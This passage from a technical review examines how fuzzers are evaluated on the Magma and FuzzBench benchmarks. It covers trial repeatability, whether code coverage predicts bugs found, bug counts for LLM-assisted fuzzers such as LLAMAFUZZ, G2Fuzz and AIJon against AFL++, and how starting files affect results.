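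The most direct evidence on repeatability comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*. They ran five fuzzers on eight of Magma's nine targets (all except Lua) and report 20 trials of 12 hours for each combination. They mainly studied splitting, a technique that copies the fuzzer's queue when a trial triggers a bug and continues from there in several branches. They also ran each fuzzer without splitting, which provides a baseline.

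The table adds up their results for the unmodified fuzzers over the eight targets. Dividing the mean by the pooled count gives the share of trials in which the fuzzer triggered a given bug, averaged over the bugs it triggered at least once.

| Fuzzer | Mean bugs per trial | Pooled bugs | Average share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 25.6 | 30 | 85% |
| MOPT-AFL | 24.8 | 28 | 89% |
| Honggfuzz | 22.0 | 24 | 92% |
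| AFLFast | 14.2 | 16 | 89% |
| AFL | 11.4 | 15 | 76% |
| All five | 98.0 | 113 | 87% |

A fuzzer that found a Magma bug at all thus found it in about 87% of its trials. The mean and the pooled count rank the five fuzzers in the same order overall, but they can compare fuzzers differently on individual targets. In SQLite, AFL and AFL++ both have a pooled count of two bugs, but AFL averaged 0.4 per trial and AFL++ averaged 1.8.

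The high share partly reflects how easy the triggered bugs are. In 17 of the 40 combinations of fuzzer and target, every trial triggered bugs at the same rate. Liu and colleagues explain that on such targets the planted bugs turn up within minutes of the start of every trial. By contrast, on FuzzBench, where they counted distinct crash signatures instead of planted bugs, the number AFL++ found in Poppler ranged from 1 to 13 across 20 trials. The share also leaves out every bug that the fuzzer missed in all its trials, including any it would have found with one more trial.

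A fuzzer can find the same number of bugs in every trial without always finding the same ones. AFL++ apparently did this on PHP, much like fuzzer A in the invented example. It averaged two bugs per trial with zero variance, but the pooled count was three.

The 87% is less certain because the figures for the unmodified fuzzers may come from five trials per combination instead of 20. All 40 of their means are multiples of 0.2, as five trials would always produce, whereas 20 trials should also produce values like 1.35 or 2.7. Liu and colleagues don't explain this, and elsewhere they account for 1,592 of 1,600 trials, which fits 20 per combination. If the figures do come from five trials, the pooled counts probably leave out some rarely triggered bugs, and the true share over 20 trials would be lower.

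Splitting raised the sum of the means from 98.0 to 113.9 and never lowered a mean in any combination. It also raised the pooled total, from 113 to 137, so the average share of trials that found a given bug fell slightly, to 83%. Presumably the additional bugs were harder ones that only some trials found. These counts don't adjust for the extra processor time that the branches use, but splitting also found more bugs per processor-hour in 38 of the 40 combinations.

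AFL++ triggered one SQLite bug in none of 20 ordinary trials and in all 20 trials with splitting. Extra computing time alone is a poor explanation for the difference, since the bug never appeared in the combined computing time of all 20 ordinary trials. At 95% confidence, the chance of triggering it was below 14% per ordinary trial and above 86% per trial with splitting. If there had been only ten ordinary trials, all failures, the upper limit would have been 26% instead of 14%.

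Liu and colleagues recommend about 20 trials of at least 12 hours, and consider ten enough for exploratory work. They base this on FuzzBench data, which they used to test how often they could distinguish two fuzzers by how much their results vary. With 12-hour trials, they could distinguish 49% of the 51 pairs they examined using ten trials, and 65% using 20. Because the recommendation is based on ranking fuzzers by consistency, comparing bug counts on Magma may require more or fewer trials.

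None of the five fuzzers uses a language model. Liu and colleagues also exclude from their theory any LLM-assisted fuzzer whose mutations change unpredictably during a run, because the theory assumes fixed mutation rules. A model may add variation if it writes different files or generators each time. Researchers would miss that variation if they repeated only the fuzzing with one set of model-written files, however many trials they ran.

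## Does covering more code mean finding more bugs?

Bug counts are noisy partly because there are so few bugs to count. Magma 1.2 has 138, while *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) lists about 185,000 branches for Poppler alone. Coverage, the amount of a target's code that the inputs have run, therefore gives researchers far more data per trial. Schloegel and colleagues found some form of it in 77% of the 150 papers they reviewed. But people use fuzzers to find bugs, so higher coverage matters only if it usually comes with more bugs found.

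### Branches, edges and how to count them

An if-statement has two branches, one for each outcome of its condition. Branch coverage is the number or share of branches that the inputs have exercised. An edge is a jump from one block of code to another. Some edges depend on a condition and others are unconditional, so a program usually has a different number of edges than branches. But usage is loose, and Madadi and colleagues label their branch counts "edges".

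AFL and its relatives record edges during fuzzing in a fixed-size table, where two edges may share an entry. Schloegel and colleagues cite a study in which such collisions made the reported coverage up to 9% too low. FuzzBench measures branch coverage separately from the fuzzing run. At regular intervals, it collects the files the fuzzer has saved and runs them on another copy of the target that was compiled with counters. It uses the same copy for every fuzzer.

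The measured difference in coverage between fuzzers can depend on which copy of the target is used. FishFuzz, a fuzzer from 2023, also counted edges inside the checks that AddressSanitizer adds, so it kept inputs that other fuzzers discarded. Its developers then measured every fuzzer on FishFuzz's own copy of the target. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated this on cxxfilt, FishFuzz covered 8.44% more edges than AFL++. On a copy with AFL's standard counters, it covered 1.69% more.

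The way branches are counted can also affect how fuzzers compare. In *The Things That Count*, Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026) checked FuzzBench's measurements on three programs. One was the text-layout library HarfBuzz, which relies on C++ templates, a feature that makes the compiler generate several versions of the same function. FuzzBench's total doesn't count each version separately. By that measure, the fuzzer LibAFL covered a median of 11,073 branches and AFL++ covered 10,920. When Holl and colleagues counted every version in the same trials, both medians nearly doubled, to 21,042.5 for LibAFL and 21,044 for AFL++, and LibAFL's small lead became a tie.

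Readers therefore can't compare branch counts from two papers unless the tool, the build of the target and the counting rule all match. Often they can't check whether these match, because 45% of the papers in Schloegel and colleagues' review didn't explain clearly how they measured coverage.

AFL also counts "paths", which are roughly the inputs it saved because they made the program behave in a new way. This count is a poor substitute for branch coverage. EcoFuzz, a 2020 fuzzer, found the most paths in its developers' evaluation, but when Schloegel and colleagues re-ran it on three of the programs from that evaluation, it covered fewer branches than AFL on all three.

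### Why running the faulty code isn't enough

A fuzzer can't trigger a bug without running the faulty code, so finding any of the 50 bugs that no fuzzer reached in the Magma 1.3 test would require covering more code. But the fuzzers reached another 34 bugs and triggered none of them.

In a hypothetical program where a division fails when a or b is zero, an input with a = 2 and b = 3 runs the faulty line without triggering the bug, and the line counts as covered. A later input with a = 0 triggers the bug but may not cover any new branches.

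With a sanitizer, triggering a bug often means covering the branch where one of the sanitizer's checks fails. Böhme and colleagues point out that this branch may be as hard to cover as the bug is to trigger. Other bugs require a particular sequence of steps in different parts of the program, and covering each part separately doesn't produce that sequence.

Extra coverage may also come from code that contains few bugs of the kind a tester wants. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared OSS-Fuzz with LISA, a tool in which a language model writes tests for libraries. LISA covered more code in most libraries, but OSS-Fuzz covered more in SQLite and libpng, where many branches handle malformed input. According to the paper, covering those branches rarely led to functional bugs, in which a program does the wrong thing without necessarily crashing. Such coverage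 may be more useful on Magma, where many of the bugs are memory errors.

### Strong correlation, moderate agreement

Böhme and colleagues ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 trials of 23 hours for each combination. They planted no bugs in the programs. The trials produced 341,595 bug reports, which they grouped automatically into 409 apparent bugs. Two engineers then removed the remaining duplicates, leaving 235. Seventeen of the programs yielded enough bugs to analyse.

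They first compared the average number of branches covered with the average number of bugs found at successive times during the trials. Spearman's rank correlation averaged 0.91, ranging from 0.61 on libgit2, a version control library, to almost 1 on the data library Arrow. These correlations are not strong evidence for coverage, because both totals can only grow during a run. They would correlate even if they were unrelated, much as a child's height correlates with the number of films the child has seen.

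Someone choosing a fuzzer needs to know whether the one that covers more code in a day also finds more bugs in that day. The evidence that it does is much weaker. The ten fuzzers' rankings by branches covered and by bugs found had an average correlation of 0.50 after 23 hours and 0.38 after one hour.

Böhme and colleagues also compared the fuzzers in pairs. The table shows the average share of programs on which one fuzzer covered more branches but the other found more bugs.

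| Significance threshold | Disagreement when both differences had to be significant | Disagreement when only the coverage difference had to be |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.05 | 11.3% | 22.7% |
| p ≤ 0.001 | 14.1% | 20.8% |
| p ≤ 0.0001 | 4.3% | 17.9% |

The last column applies to readers of papers that report only coverage. On about one program in five, the fuzzer with significantly better coverage found fewer bugs, though some of those differences in bug counts may be due to chance. The 4.3% offers limited reassurance because it comes from only 11 pairs of fuzzers and disagreement didn't fall steadily as the threshold became stricter.

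Even 11.3% flatters coverage a little. If one fuzzer is better on most programs by either measure, the two measures will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa averaged 0.53 when both differences were significant at the 0.05 threshold.

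*UNIFUZZ* (2020), which introduced a platform for comparing fuzzers, reported that correlations between line coverage and the number of unique bugs found were mostly below 0.60. Klees and colleagues had already recommended counting bugs directly because the correlation might be weak.

### Which of the two measures is noisier?

Disagreement between coverage and bugs doesn't show which of them is at fault. Böhme returned to the question in 2026 with Madadi and colleagues, whose split-half experiment ranks the same fuzzers on two random halves of a benchmark. Besides comparing bugs with bugs, they compared coverage with coverage, and coverage on one half with bugs on the other. These are the average correlations:

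| Comparison between halves | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, the coverage fuzzers achieved predicted their bug ranking on new programs better than the bugs they had found did. On Magma, which has more bugs per program for the fuzzers to differ on, the two measures predicted it equally well.

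Noise lowers the agreement between any two measures, even if they would rank the fuzzers identically without it. A standard correction, which Madadi and colleagues don't apply, divides the correlation between the measures by the square root of the product of their own split-half correlations:

```
Magma:      0.613 / √(0.782 × 0.603) = 0.89
FuzzBench:  0.634 / √(0.843 × 0.373) = 1.13
```

A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the correction is rough with only eight or nine fuzzers. Still, both results suggest that noise explains most of the disagreement, at least in rankings averaged over many programs. The 2022 study probably made coverage look worse than it is.

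Coverage may still be too coarse to rank fuzzers of similar strength. On Magma, the same four fuzzers (AFL++, MOPT-AFL, Honggfuzz and SymCC-AFL) nearly always took the top four places by coverage. Much of the agreement between coverage and bugs found may therefore come from separating strong fuzzers from weak ones, which is easier than separating AFL++ from a modified AFL++. Results from a single program are also a poor guide to results on others. Coverage on one Magma driver had a correlation of only 0.19 with bugs on another.

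### LLAMAFUZZ's extra branches

None of the fuzzers in these studies used a language model. *LLAMAFUZZ* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) added one to AFL++. It further trained Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on about 10,000 pairs of files for each target. Each pair consisted of a file and a mutated version that had done something useful, such as running new code or causing a crash. During fuzzing, the model proposes mutations while AFL++ continues with its own, so AFL++ doesn't have to wait for the slower model.

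Zhang and colleagues measured branch coverage with afl-cov on 15 drivers from nine projects, and report ten 24-hour trials. They write that LLAMAFUZZ covered significantly more branches than AFL++ on 11 drivers, but only nine of their p-values are below the 0.05 threshold they set. The table shows those nine. Its last column gives LLAMAFUZZ's lead in a second comparison, where AFL++ also started with a selection of files from the model's training data.

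| Driver | AFL++ | LLAMAFUZZ | Lead | Lead when AFL++ had training files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binutils, nm | 9,017 | 13,969 | 55% | 27% |
| binutils, objcopy | 12,494 | 22,118 | 77% | 63% |
| binutils, readelf | 4,437 | 6,552 | 48% | 13% |
| binutils, strings | 5,295 | 6,441 | 22% | 23% |
| bloaty | 5,722 | 5,972 | 4% | 1% |
| freetype2 | 9,978 | 10,521 | 5% | −3% |
| grok | 2,313 | 3,721 | 61% | 42% |
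| kamailio, messages | 2,692 | 3,743 | 39% | 48% |
| libavc, AVC | 9,838 | 9,872 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Some of these gains are far too large to be quirks of counting, but they are uneven. Four of the nine drivers belong to binutils, a collection of tools for compiled programs, and on three of the others the lead was about 5% or less. With the training files alone, AFL++ closed half the gap on nm and took the lead on freetype2, so part of the advantage came from those files rather than from what the model did with them.

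On the other six drivers the difference wasn't significant. On one of them, a second libavc driver, LLAMAFUZZ's average was 75% higher, with an effect size (Â12) of 0.87, yet the p-value was 0.08. With ten trials per fuzzer, that effect size would give a p-value below 0.01, so perhaps some trials failed or are missing from the comparison.

The further training raised coverage considerably. On nm, Llama 2 without it reached 10,247 branches, and its gain over AFL++ was about a quarter of the fully trained version's. The newer Llama 3 reached 12,711 without it and 14,423 with it. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other small models, and both beat Llama 2 on all three drivers tested.

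These results can't show whether the extra branches led to extra bugs. None of the 15 drivers belongs to a Magma target, and Zhang and colleagues don't report coverage for the Magma programs, on which LLAMAFUZZ's pooled count was 47 bugs and AFL++'s was 46. A large lead in coverage on some programs and a small lead in bugs on others are compatible with almost any relationship between coverage and bugs. SeedAIchemy's evaluation provides a little more evidence, since its sets of starting files ranked in the same order by coverage and by bugs.

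A language model could plausibly change the relationship between coverage and bugs found. A model that writes valid files may get past the early checks and run a lot of new code, but with ordinary values that never meet the conditions that trigger a bug. Its coverage would then overstate how well it finds bugs. An agent that reads the source code and tests one suspicious line could trigger a bug while covering very little code. Böhme and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to fuzzers that work very differently from the ones they tested.

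The closest evidence about models comes from ordinary software tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found a moderate to strong correlation between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but a contrasting result when that code contained the bug. A model may treat the faulty behaviour as intended and write a test that accepts it. Fuzzers are less exposed to this problem because a crash or a sanitizer reveals the fault regardless of how the model interpreted the code.

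### When coverage is the better measure

Coverage is most useful where bugs are scarce. Böhme and colleagues chose programs with a history of many bugs, but still had to leave out seven of the 24 because too few fuzzers found any bugs. On a well-tested program, two fuzzers may both find no bugs in a day, and then coverage is the only result that can distinguish them.

Coverage also gives a stable ranking sooner. On Magma, Madadi and colleagues found that the coverage ranking after 90 minutes had a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking after 23 hours. The bug ranking took almost 20 hours to reach that correlation. Eight of the 18 drivers were enough to reproduce the full coverage ranking at the same correlation, while the bug ranking needed 14. This is a considerable saving for a developer who wants to test many versions of an LLM-assisted fuzzer and has to pay for the model each time.

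Böhme and colleagues recommend that researchers publishing claims about finding bugs report both coverage and bugs found, use the same coverage tool for every fuzzer, and test at least ten programs. This was awkward on Magma, which doesn't record coverage, until Madadi and colleagues recently published a version that does. Researchers can now measure the branches an LLM-assisted fuzzer covers and the bugs it triggers in the same trials.

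## Do fuzzers with a language model trigger more Magma bugs than AFL++?

The published comparisons are mixed, and the differences in bug counts are small. LLAMAFUZZ triggered 47 bugs and AFL++ 46. G2Fuzz, whose model writes input generators, led AFL++ by one bug on three drivers and tied it on three others. Another LLM-assisted fuzzer triggered four fewer bugs than AFL++. A fourth fuzzer's developers report a clear win but don't give the counts in their text. So far, there is stronger evidence that a model can help a fuzzer trigger some bugs sooner than there is that it helps trigger more bugs.

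### LLAMAFUZZ, 47 bugs to 46

Zhang and colleagues ran LLAMAFUZZ in 24-hour trials on 21 drivers from all nine projects in Magma 1.2, using Magma's own starting files. AFL++ was the most important baseline because LLAMAFUZZ is AFL++ with a language model added. The table shows how many of the 138 planted bugs each fuzzer triggered in at least one trial.

| Fuzzer | Pooled bugs |
|---|---|
| LLAMAFUZZ | 47 |
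| AFL++ | 46 |
| MOPT-AFL | 42 |
| Honggfuzz | 37 |
| FairFuzz | 31 |

LLAMAFUZZ and AFL++ triggered 43 of the same bugs. By subtraction, LLAMAFUZZ triggered four that AFL++ missed, and AFL++ triggered three that LLAMAFUZZ missed. Seven bugs can't be split more evenly than four to three, so these counts alone give no reason to think that either fuzzer tends to trigger more.

In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote that LLAMAFUZZ beat its top competitor "by 41 bugs on average". In the results section, however, 41 is the average number of bugs that LLAMAFUZZ itself triggered. A lead of 41 would mean that the top competitor averaged zero, but AFL++ triggered 46 different bugs over its ten trials. Zhang and colleagues corrected the wording in the version published in April 2026.

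LLAMAFUZZ's average per trial is higher than AFL++'s, but the size of the lead is harder to determine because Zhang and colleagues show AFL++'s average only in a chart.

### Three trials or ten?

It is also unclear how many trials the LLAMAFUZZ figures come from. According to the preprint, Zhang and colleagues ran LLAMAFUZZ three times on Magma, because they were short of graphics processors, and the other fuzzers ten times. In the published version they write that they repeated each experiment ten times, but they do so in a paragraph about the OSS-Fuzz programs on which they measured coverage. Several of the coverage averages changed between the two versions, as they would after further trials, but the Magma figures in the text, which are all five pooled counts, the average of 41 and the speed results, stayed the same. The Magma figures therefore probably still come from three trials of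 LLAMAFUZZ and ten of each other fuzzer.

If so, the pooled counts put LLAMAFUZZ at a disadvantage. A bug with a 10% chance of being triggered in each trial has only a 27% chance of being triggered at least once in three trials, compared with 65% in ten. With seven more trials, LLAMAFUZZ might well have triggered more than 47 bugs.

The speed results look better for LLAMAFUZZ than the counts do. Zhang and colleagues report that it was significantly faster than AFL++ on 29 of the 43 shared bugs and took about as long on the other 14. Even if AFL++ had been slightly faster on all 14, a split as uneven as 29 to 14 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, assuming the bugs are independent. The size of the speedup is less clear because the paper shows the times only as shades of blue in a chart.

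Here, though, an unequal number of trials would favour LLAMAFUZZ. Zhang and colleagues estimated the times with the exponential method, which includes the hours of failed trials. Suppose two equally good fuzzers each trigger a rare bug once, after 12 hours, but one had three trials and the other ten. The estimate is 60 hours for the fuzzer with three trials and 228 for the one with ten, so the fuzzer with three looks nearly four times as fast. It would also miss the bug in every trial more often, but then the bug wouldn't be among the shared ones. This could explain some of the 29 results but not all, since LLAMAFUZZ triggered most of its bugs in most trials.

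Only LLAMAFUZZ triggered the bugs SQL003 in SQLite, and XML002 and XML006 in libxml2. XML006 is an overflow that can occur when libxml2 writes a nested description of an XML element into a fixed-size buffer. Zhang and colleagues argue that random mutation isn't enough to trigger it and that a fuzzer must take some account of the file's structure. This is plausible, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often LLAMAFUZZ triggered the bug, which they don't state in the text. If it did so in one of three trials and AFL++ in none of ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.23. With three successes out of three, the p-value would be below 0.01.

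In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues ranked LLAMAFUZZ first on six of the nine projects, second on libpng, and third on OpenSSL and Poppler. On Poppler it triggered six bugs, while AFL++ and MOPT-AFL triggered seven. They attribute this to most PDF files being too long for the model to process, but having fewer trials could explain a gap of one bug just as well.

### G2Fuzz, one bug ahead on three drivers

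G2Fuzz avoids the problem of long files because its model writes a short Python program that generates the file. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from LLAMAFUZZ's, compared G2Fuzz with five other fuzzers on Magma. Three of these, AFL++, MOPT and AFLFast, ran on the same version of AFL++ with RedQueen switched on. RedQueen finds values that the program compares with its input and tries writing them into the input, which makes AFL++ a stronger baseline. The other two were libFuzzer and its variant Entropic.

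The experimenters ran five trials and left out programs that read text. They also left out OpenSSL, because its starting files have no extensions to identify their format. The table covers six drivers from three projects (libpng, libtiff and Poppler), which together contain 43 of Magma's planted bugs.

| Fuzzer | pdfimages | pdftoppm | pdf_fuzzer | tiffcp | tiff_read_rgba_fuzzer | libpng_read_fuzzer |
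|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2Fuzz | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| AFL++ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| MOPT | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AFLFast | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| libFuzzer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Entropic | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Kunpeng Zhang and colleagues write that G2Fuzz uncovered the most bugs in all programs. This is true only if ties count, since AFL++ found as many bugs on three of the six drivers and MOPT did on two. No other fuzzer beat G2Fuzz on any driver, but it never led AFL++ by more than one bug.

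The rows add up to 32 for G2Fuzz and 29 for AFL++, but these totals can count the same bug more than once. The three Poppler drivers use the same library, so the extra bug on pdftoppm may be the same as the extra one on pdfimages, and AFL++ may even have triggered it through pdf_fuzzer. The table doesn't label the bugs, so readers can't tell whether G2Fuzz triggered three bugs that AFL++ missed on every driver, or none.

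With only five trials per fuzzer, a single extra bug is also weak evidence of a difference. G2Fuzz would have to trigger the bug in at least four trials, and AFL++ in none, for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. Kunpeng Zhang and colleagues report pooled totals without saying how many trials triggered each bug. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their other experiments, but they don't name the model or give the trial length in the Magma part of the paper.

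### SDLLMFuzz, a win without numbers

*SDLLMFuzz* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim but gives the least detail. In this tool, a language model writes starting files for AFL++. When an input causes a crash, a debugger extracts details such as its location and the functions active at the time. The tool then adds a description of the crash to its next request to the model, which writes more files.

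Zou and colleagues compared SDLLMFuzz with plain AFL++ and with a version in which the model writes files but receives no information about crashes. The second baseline separates the benefit of the files from that of the feedback. They report that the full tool had the highest average and median bug counts after 24 hours, varied less between runs and triggered most bugs faster. It kept its lead after 48 hours.

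They also removed parts of the tool one at a time. Performance fell most without the model-written files and less without the crash information. That order is plausible because crash information exists only after AFL++ has found a crash, and some of Magma's bugs never cause one.

The charts show the direction of these results, and readers can judge whether the baselines were sensible. But the text gives no bug counts or trigger times, so readers can't get the size of the lead from it. Zou and colleagues write that SDLLMFuzz "significantly outperforms" the alternatives, but they report no significance test. They don't name the model or say how many "multiple runs" they did, so nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper alone. They list libxml2, libpng, libsndfile, OpenSSL and SQLite as targets, but single out only the first three for significant improvements.

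They give few figures, but they do report that doubling the running time from 24 to 48 hours typically raised bug counts by 5% to 10%. LLAMAFUZZ's pooled lead over AFL++ was about 2%, so running AFL++ for a second day might have found as many extra bugs as adding the model did.

### AIJon, four bugs behind

The clearest negative result is in *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026). AIJon uses a model to add annotations to the target's source code. These extra lines report the values of chosen variables to the fuzzer, which then treats a new value as progress even if the input covers no new code.

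A maze game shows why such annotations might help. A coverage-guided fuzzer soon exercises the code for moving in each direction, and after that it can't distinguish an input that gets close to the exit from one that stays at the start. If an annotation gives the fuzzer the player's position, the fuzzer keeps every input that reaches a new square. Human experts had written such annotations for an earlier tool, IJON, with good results on games and on programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge. In AIJon, GPT-4.1 writes the annotations and o3 reviews them.

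Vadayath and colleagues gave the models the location and fault condition of each planted bug, which is far more help than LLAMAFUZZ or G2Fuzz had. They scored AIJon on 72 bugs that AFL++ had reached in at least half of its trials. The baseline ran two copies of plain AFL++ that shared files, and AIJon replaced one of them with a copy that used the models' annotations. They ran ten 24-hour trials and later repeated the experiment with annotations they wrote themselves.

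| | AFL++ | With model-written annotations | With human-written annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled bugs | 38 | 34 | 37 |
| AFL++'s bugs missed | – | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs that AFL++ missed | – | 0 | 2 |
| Faster than AFL++ | – | 16 of 34 shared bugs | 14 of 35 shared bugs |

With the model-written annotations, the fuzzer triggered no new bugs and missed four that it triggered without them. If each of the four had been equally likely to be gained or lost, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight, so the loss may be due to chance. But the results show no sign of the improvement that Vadayath and colleagues expected. AIJon was faster on 16 bugs, by an average of 38%, and slower on 18, so reporting only the 38% would wrongly suggest an improvement.

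The models were probably not the main problem, because the human-written annotations didn't beat AFL++ either. Vadayath and colleagues blame how the annotations redirect the fuzzer's effort. With the human-written annotations, the fuzzer first triggered a libtiff bug labelled TIF012 after reaching it about 4 million times. By the end of the day it had reached the bug almost 64 million times, although triggering it again added nothing to the score. Meanwhile, it reached other bugs less often. AFL++ reached XML003 almost 7 million times on average and triggered it, while the annotated version reached it only about 400,000 times and didn't trigger it.

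Extra guidance can therefore make a fuzzer miss bugs even when it points to the right code, because each run that tests one part of a program leaves fewer runs for the rest. The same could happen to a fuzzer whose model proposes mutations or new files, if those lead it back to code it has already searched thoroughly.

### New bugs or faster triggers?

AFL++'s score differs more between these studies than it does from its rivals' scores within each study. On Magma 1.2's set of 138 bugs, AFL++ triggered 46 in the LLAMAFUZZ evaluation and 38 in the AIJon evaluation, partly because it made no progress on libsndfile in the AIJon evaluation, which removed 18 planted bugs from the comparison. LLAMAFUZZ's 47 bugs therefore don't show that it is better than AIJon, which triggered 34, since each tool can be compared only with AFL++'s result in the same evaluation.

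Comparing the studies bug by bug is more informative, because they all use Magma's bug labels. This comparison weakens some claims that certain bugs can be triggered only with a model's help. SQL003 was one of three bugs that only LLAMAFUZZ triggered in its own evaluation, but in a further experiment by Vadayath and colleagues, a fuzzer with human-written annotations triggered it in about one trial in six. XML002 and XML006 remain better candidates for bugs that require a model, since neither is among the 38 bugs that AFL++ triggered in that study.

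*SeedSmith* provides a similar case. It tested model-written starting files for known bug locations on 23 Magma bugs with four fuzzers. None of the fuzzers triggered two of those bugs, PDF011 and SQL013, with the default starting files. In the AIJon study, however, plain AFL++ triggered PDF011, and runs with the human-written annotations triggered SQL013.

Model-written files may still save a lot of time. Five of the 23 bugs needed no fuzzing because a file from the model triggered them as soon as the program read it. AFL++ triggered all five within a day in the AIJon study without a model, so the benefit for those bugs was speed. *SeedAIchemy* also tested model-assisted starting files, in ten trials per driver, but it compared sets of files, not an LLM-assisted fuzzer with AFL++.

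The best-supported gain is in speed, and even that depends on how a tool uses the model. LLAMAFUZZ was faster than AFL++ on about two thirds of the bugs both triggered, and AIJon was faster on just under half. According to the published counts, LLAMAFUZZ triggered at most four bugs that AFL++ did not, and it missed three that AFL++ triggered. G2Fuzz triggered at most three that AFL++ did not. SDLLMFuzz may have done better, but its developers have not published the counts needed to check.

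Changes that involve no language model can achieve more. When Liu and colleagues split trials into branches after each triggered bug, they triggered a median of 52% more bugs per processor-hour across 40 combinations of fuzzer and target. The increase was statistically significant in 34 of them after correction for the number of tests. None of the LLM-assisted fuzzers has been compared with a baseline that uses splitting, and there is no obvious reason why a fuzzer couldn't use both splitting and a language model.

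The models in these studies are also old. The newest that any of the four groups name are GPT-4.1 and o3, both from 2025. Zhang and colleagues raised LLAMAFUZZ's coverage with newer models, but they didn't report a Magma run with any of those models.

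## Did both sides start from the same files and get the same resources?

Two fuzzers can get different Magma scores because one started from better files, ran on more hardware or had a useful option switched on. LLAMAFUZZ's lead over AFL++ was one pooled bug and G2Fuzz's was at most three, so even a small advantage could explain either result. The starting files, or seed corpus, are the easiest factor to study separately, because researchers can change them and keep the fuzzer the same. SeedAIchemy did this in November 2025.

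### One fuzzer, four sets of files

SeedAIchemy collects files instead of writing them. A language model proposes search queries, and the tool downloads matching files from GitHub, the web and public bug trackers. Another module searches a web archive without a model. *SeedAIchemy* tests AFL++ on all 21 drivers of Magma 1.2 with four corpora, running ten 24-hour trials for each combination of driver and corpus. The table shows the averages per trial.

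| Starting files | Bugs reached | Bugs triggered |
|---|---|---|
| One random file from Magma's corpus | 44.5 | 19.9 |
| Files from G2Fuzz's generators | 55.8 | 25.1 |
| Files from SeedAIchemy's searches | 75.9 | 33.9 |
| Magma's hand-curated corpus | 76.7 | 35.3 |

AFL++ triggered 15.4 more bugs per trial when it started from Magma's corpus than when it started from the single file. When Liu and colleagues ran several fuzzers on eight of Magma's targets, AFL++ averaged 3.6 more bugs than Honggfuzz and 14.2 more than the much older AFL. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in trial length and targets, but it shows that the choice of starting files can matter more than the choice between two good fuzzers.

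How good SeedAIchemy looks depends on which starting files it is compared with. It beat the single file by 14 bugs (70%), a statistically significant difference, and trailed Magma's corpus by 1.4 bugs (4%), which was not significant. It was also about as fast as Magma's corpus. Of the 40 bugs that AFL++ triggered from both sets of files, it triggered 22 sooner from SeedAIchemy's.

Both comparisons are useful, but for different users. SeedAIchemy helps a developer who would otherwise start from one file a lot, but it probably adds little for a project that already has a good collection of test files. Two other LLM-assisted tools, LLAMAFUZZ and G2Fuzz, started from Magma's curated files, which may have left little for a model to add. Their small leads could therefore understate how much they would help someone with poor files.

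SeedAIchemy used only the part of G2Fuzz that writes the first generators, without the part that changes them when fuzzing stalls, so the result for G2Fuzz's files is not a score for G2Fuzz itself. It also tested that part on all 21 drivers, although G2Fuzz had excluded drivers like the 13 that read text or belong to OpenSSL. In its own Magma evaluation, G2Fuzz added its files to the default corpus instead of replacing it.

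The experiment is otherwise careful. The developers built a new SeedAIchemy corpus for each trial, so the results reflect variation in the model's search queries. Some of the collected files may be old inputs that trigger Magma's bugs, although the developers removed any that crashed the target immediately. They didn't test adding SeedAIchemy's files to Magma's curated corpus, which would have shown whether the searches contributed anything new and useful.

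### Identical files can still favour one fuzzer

The choice of starting files can change how fuzzers rank, even when every fuzzer gets the same files. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (2022), Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury ranked four fuzzers by coverage on a colour-management library. With starting files that libFuzzer had produced in earlier runs, AFL++ came first and libFuzzer last. With files that AFL had produced, AFL++ fell to third and libFuzzer rose to second. The probability that a randomly chosen AFL trial would beat a randomly chosen libFuzzer trial fell from 85% to less than 1%.

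A likely reason is that AFL's files already contain most of what AFL's mutations find easily, so fuzzers of the same family have less left to discover. If the starting corpus came from long AFL++ runs, an LLM-assisted fuzzer that generates inputs differently might also beat AFL++ mainly because the corpus already included most of what AFL++ finds easily.

In their main experiment, Wolff and colleagues gave each trial its own random sample of files from the collections that OSS-Fuzz had built up over years. All the fuzzers in a trial started from the same sample. They ran 24 one-day trials on each of 11 programs and checked how the rankings changed with the properties of the files. AFL ranked higher when the files already covered more code, and AFL++ ranked higher when the files were larger. LibFuzzer ranked lower as any of the measured properties increased.

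This design would suit LLM-assisted fuzzers because it would show directly whether the benefit of a model shrinks as the starting files improve. However, FuzzBench's developers advise against using a very complete corpus because fuzzers can barely add to it, which hides real differences between them.

### Work done before the clock starts

The 24 hours of a trial usually don't include preparation. For LLAMAFUZZ, Zhang and colleagues spent about six hours per target training the model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The trial time also excludes the earlier fuzzing runs that produced the training examples.

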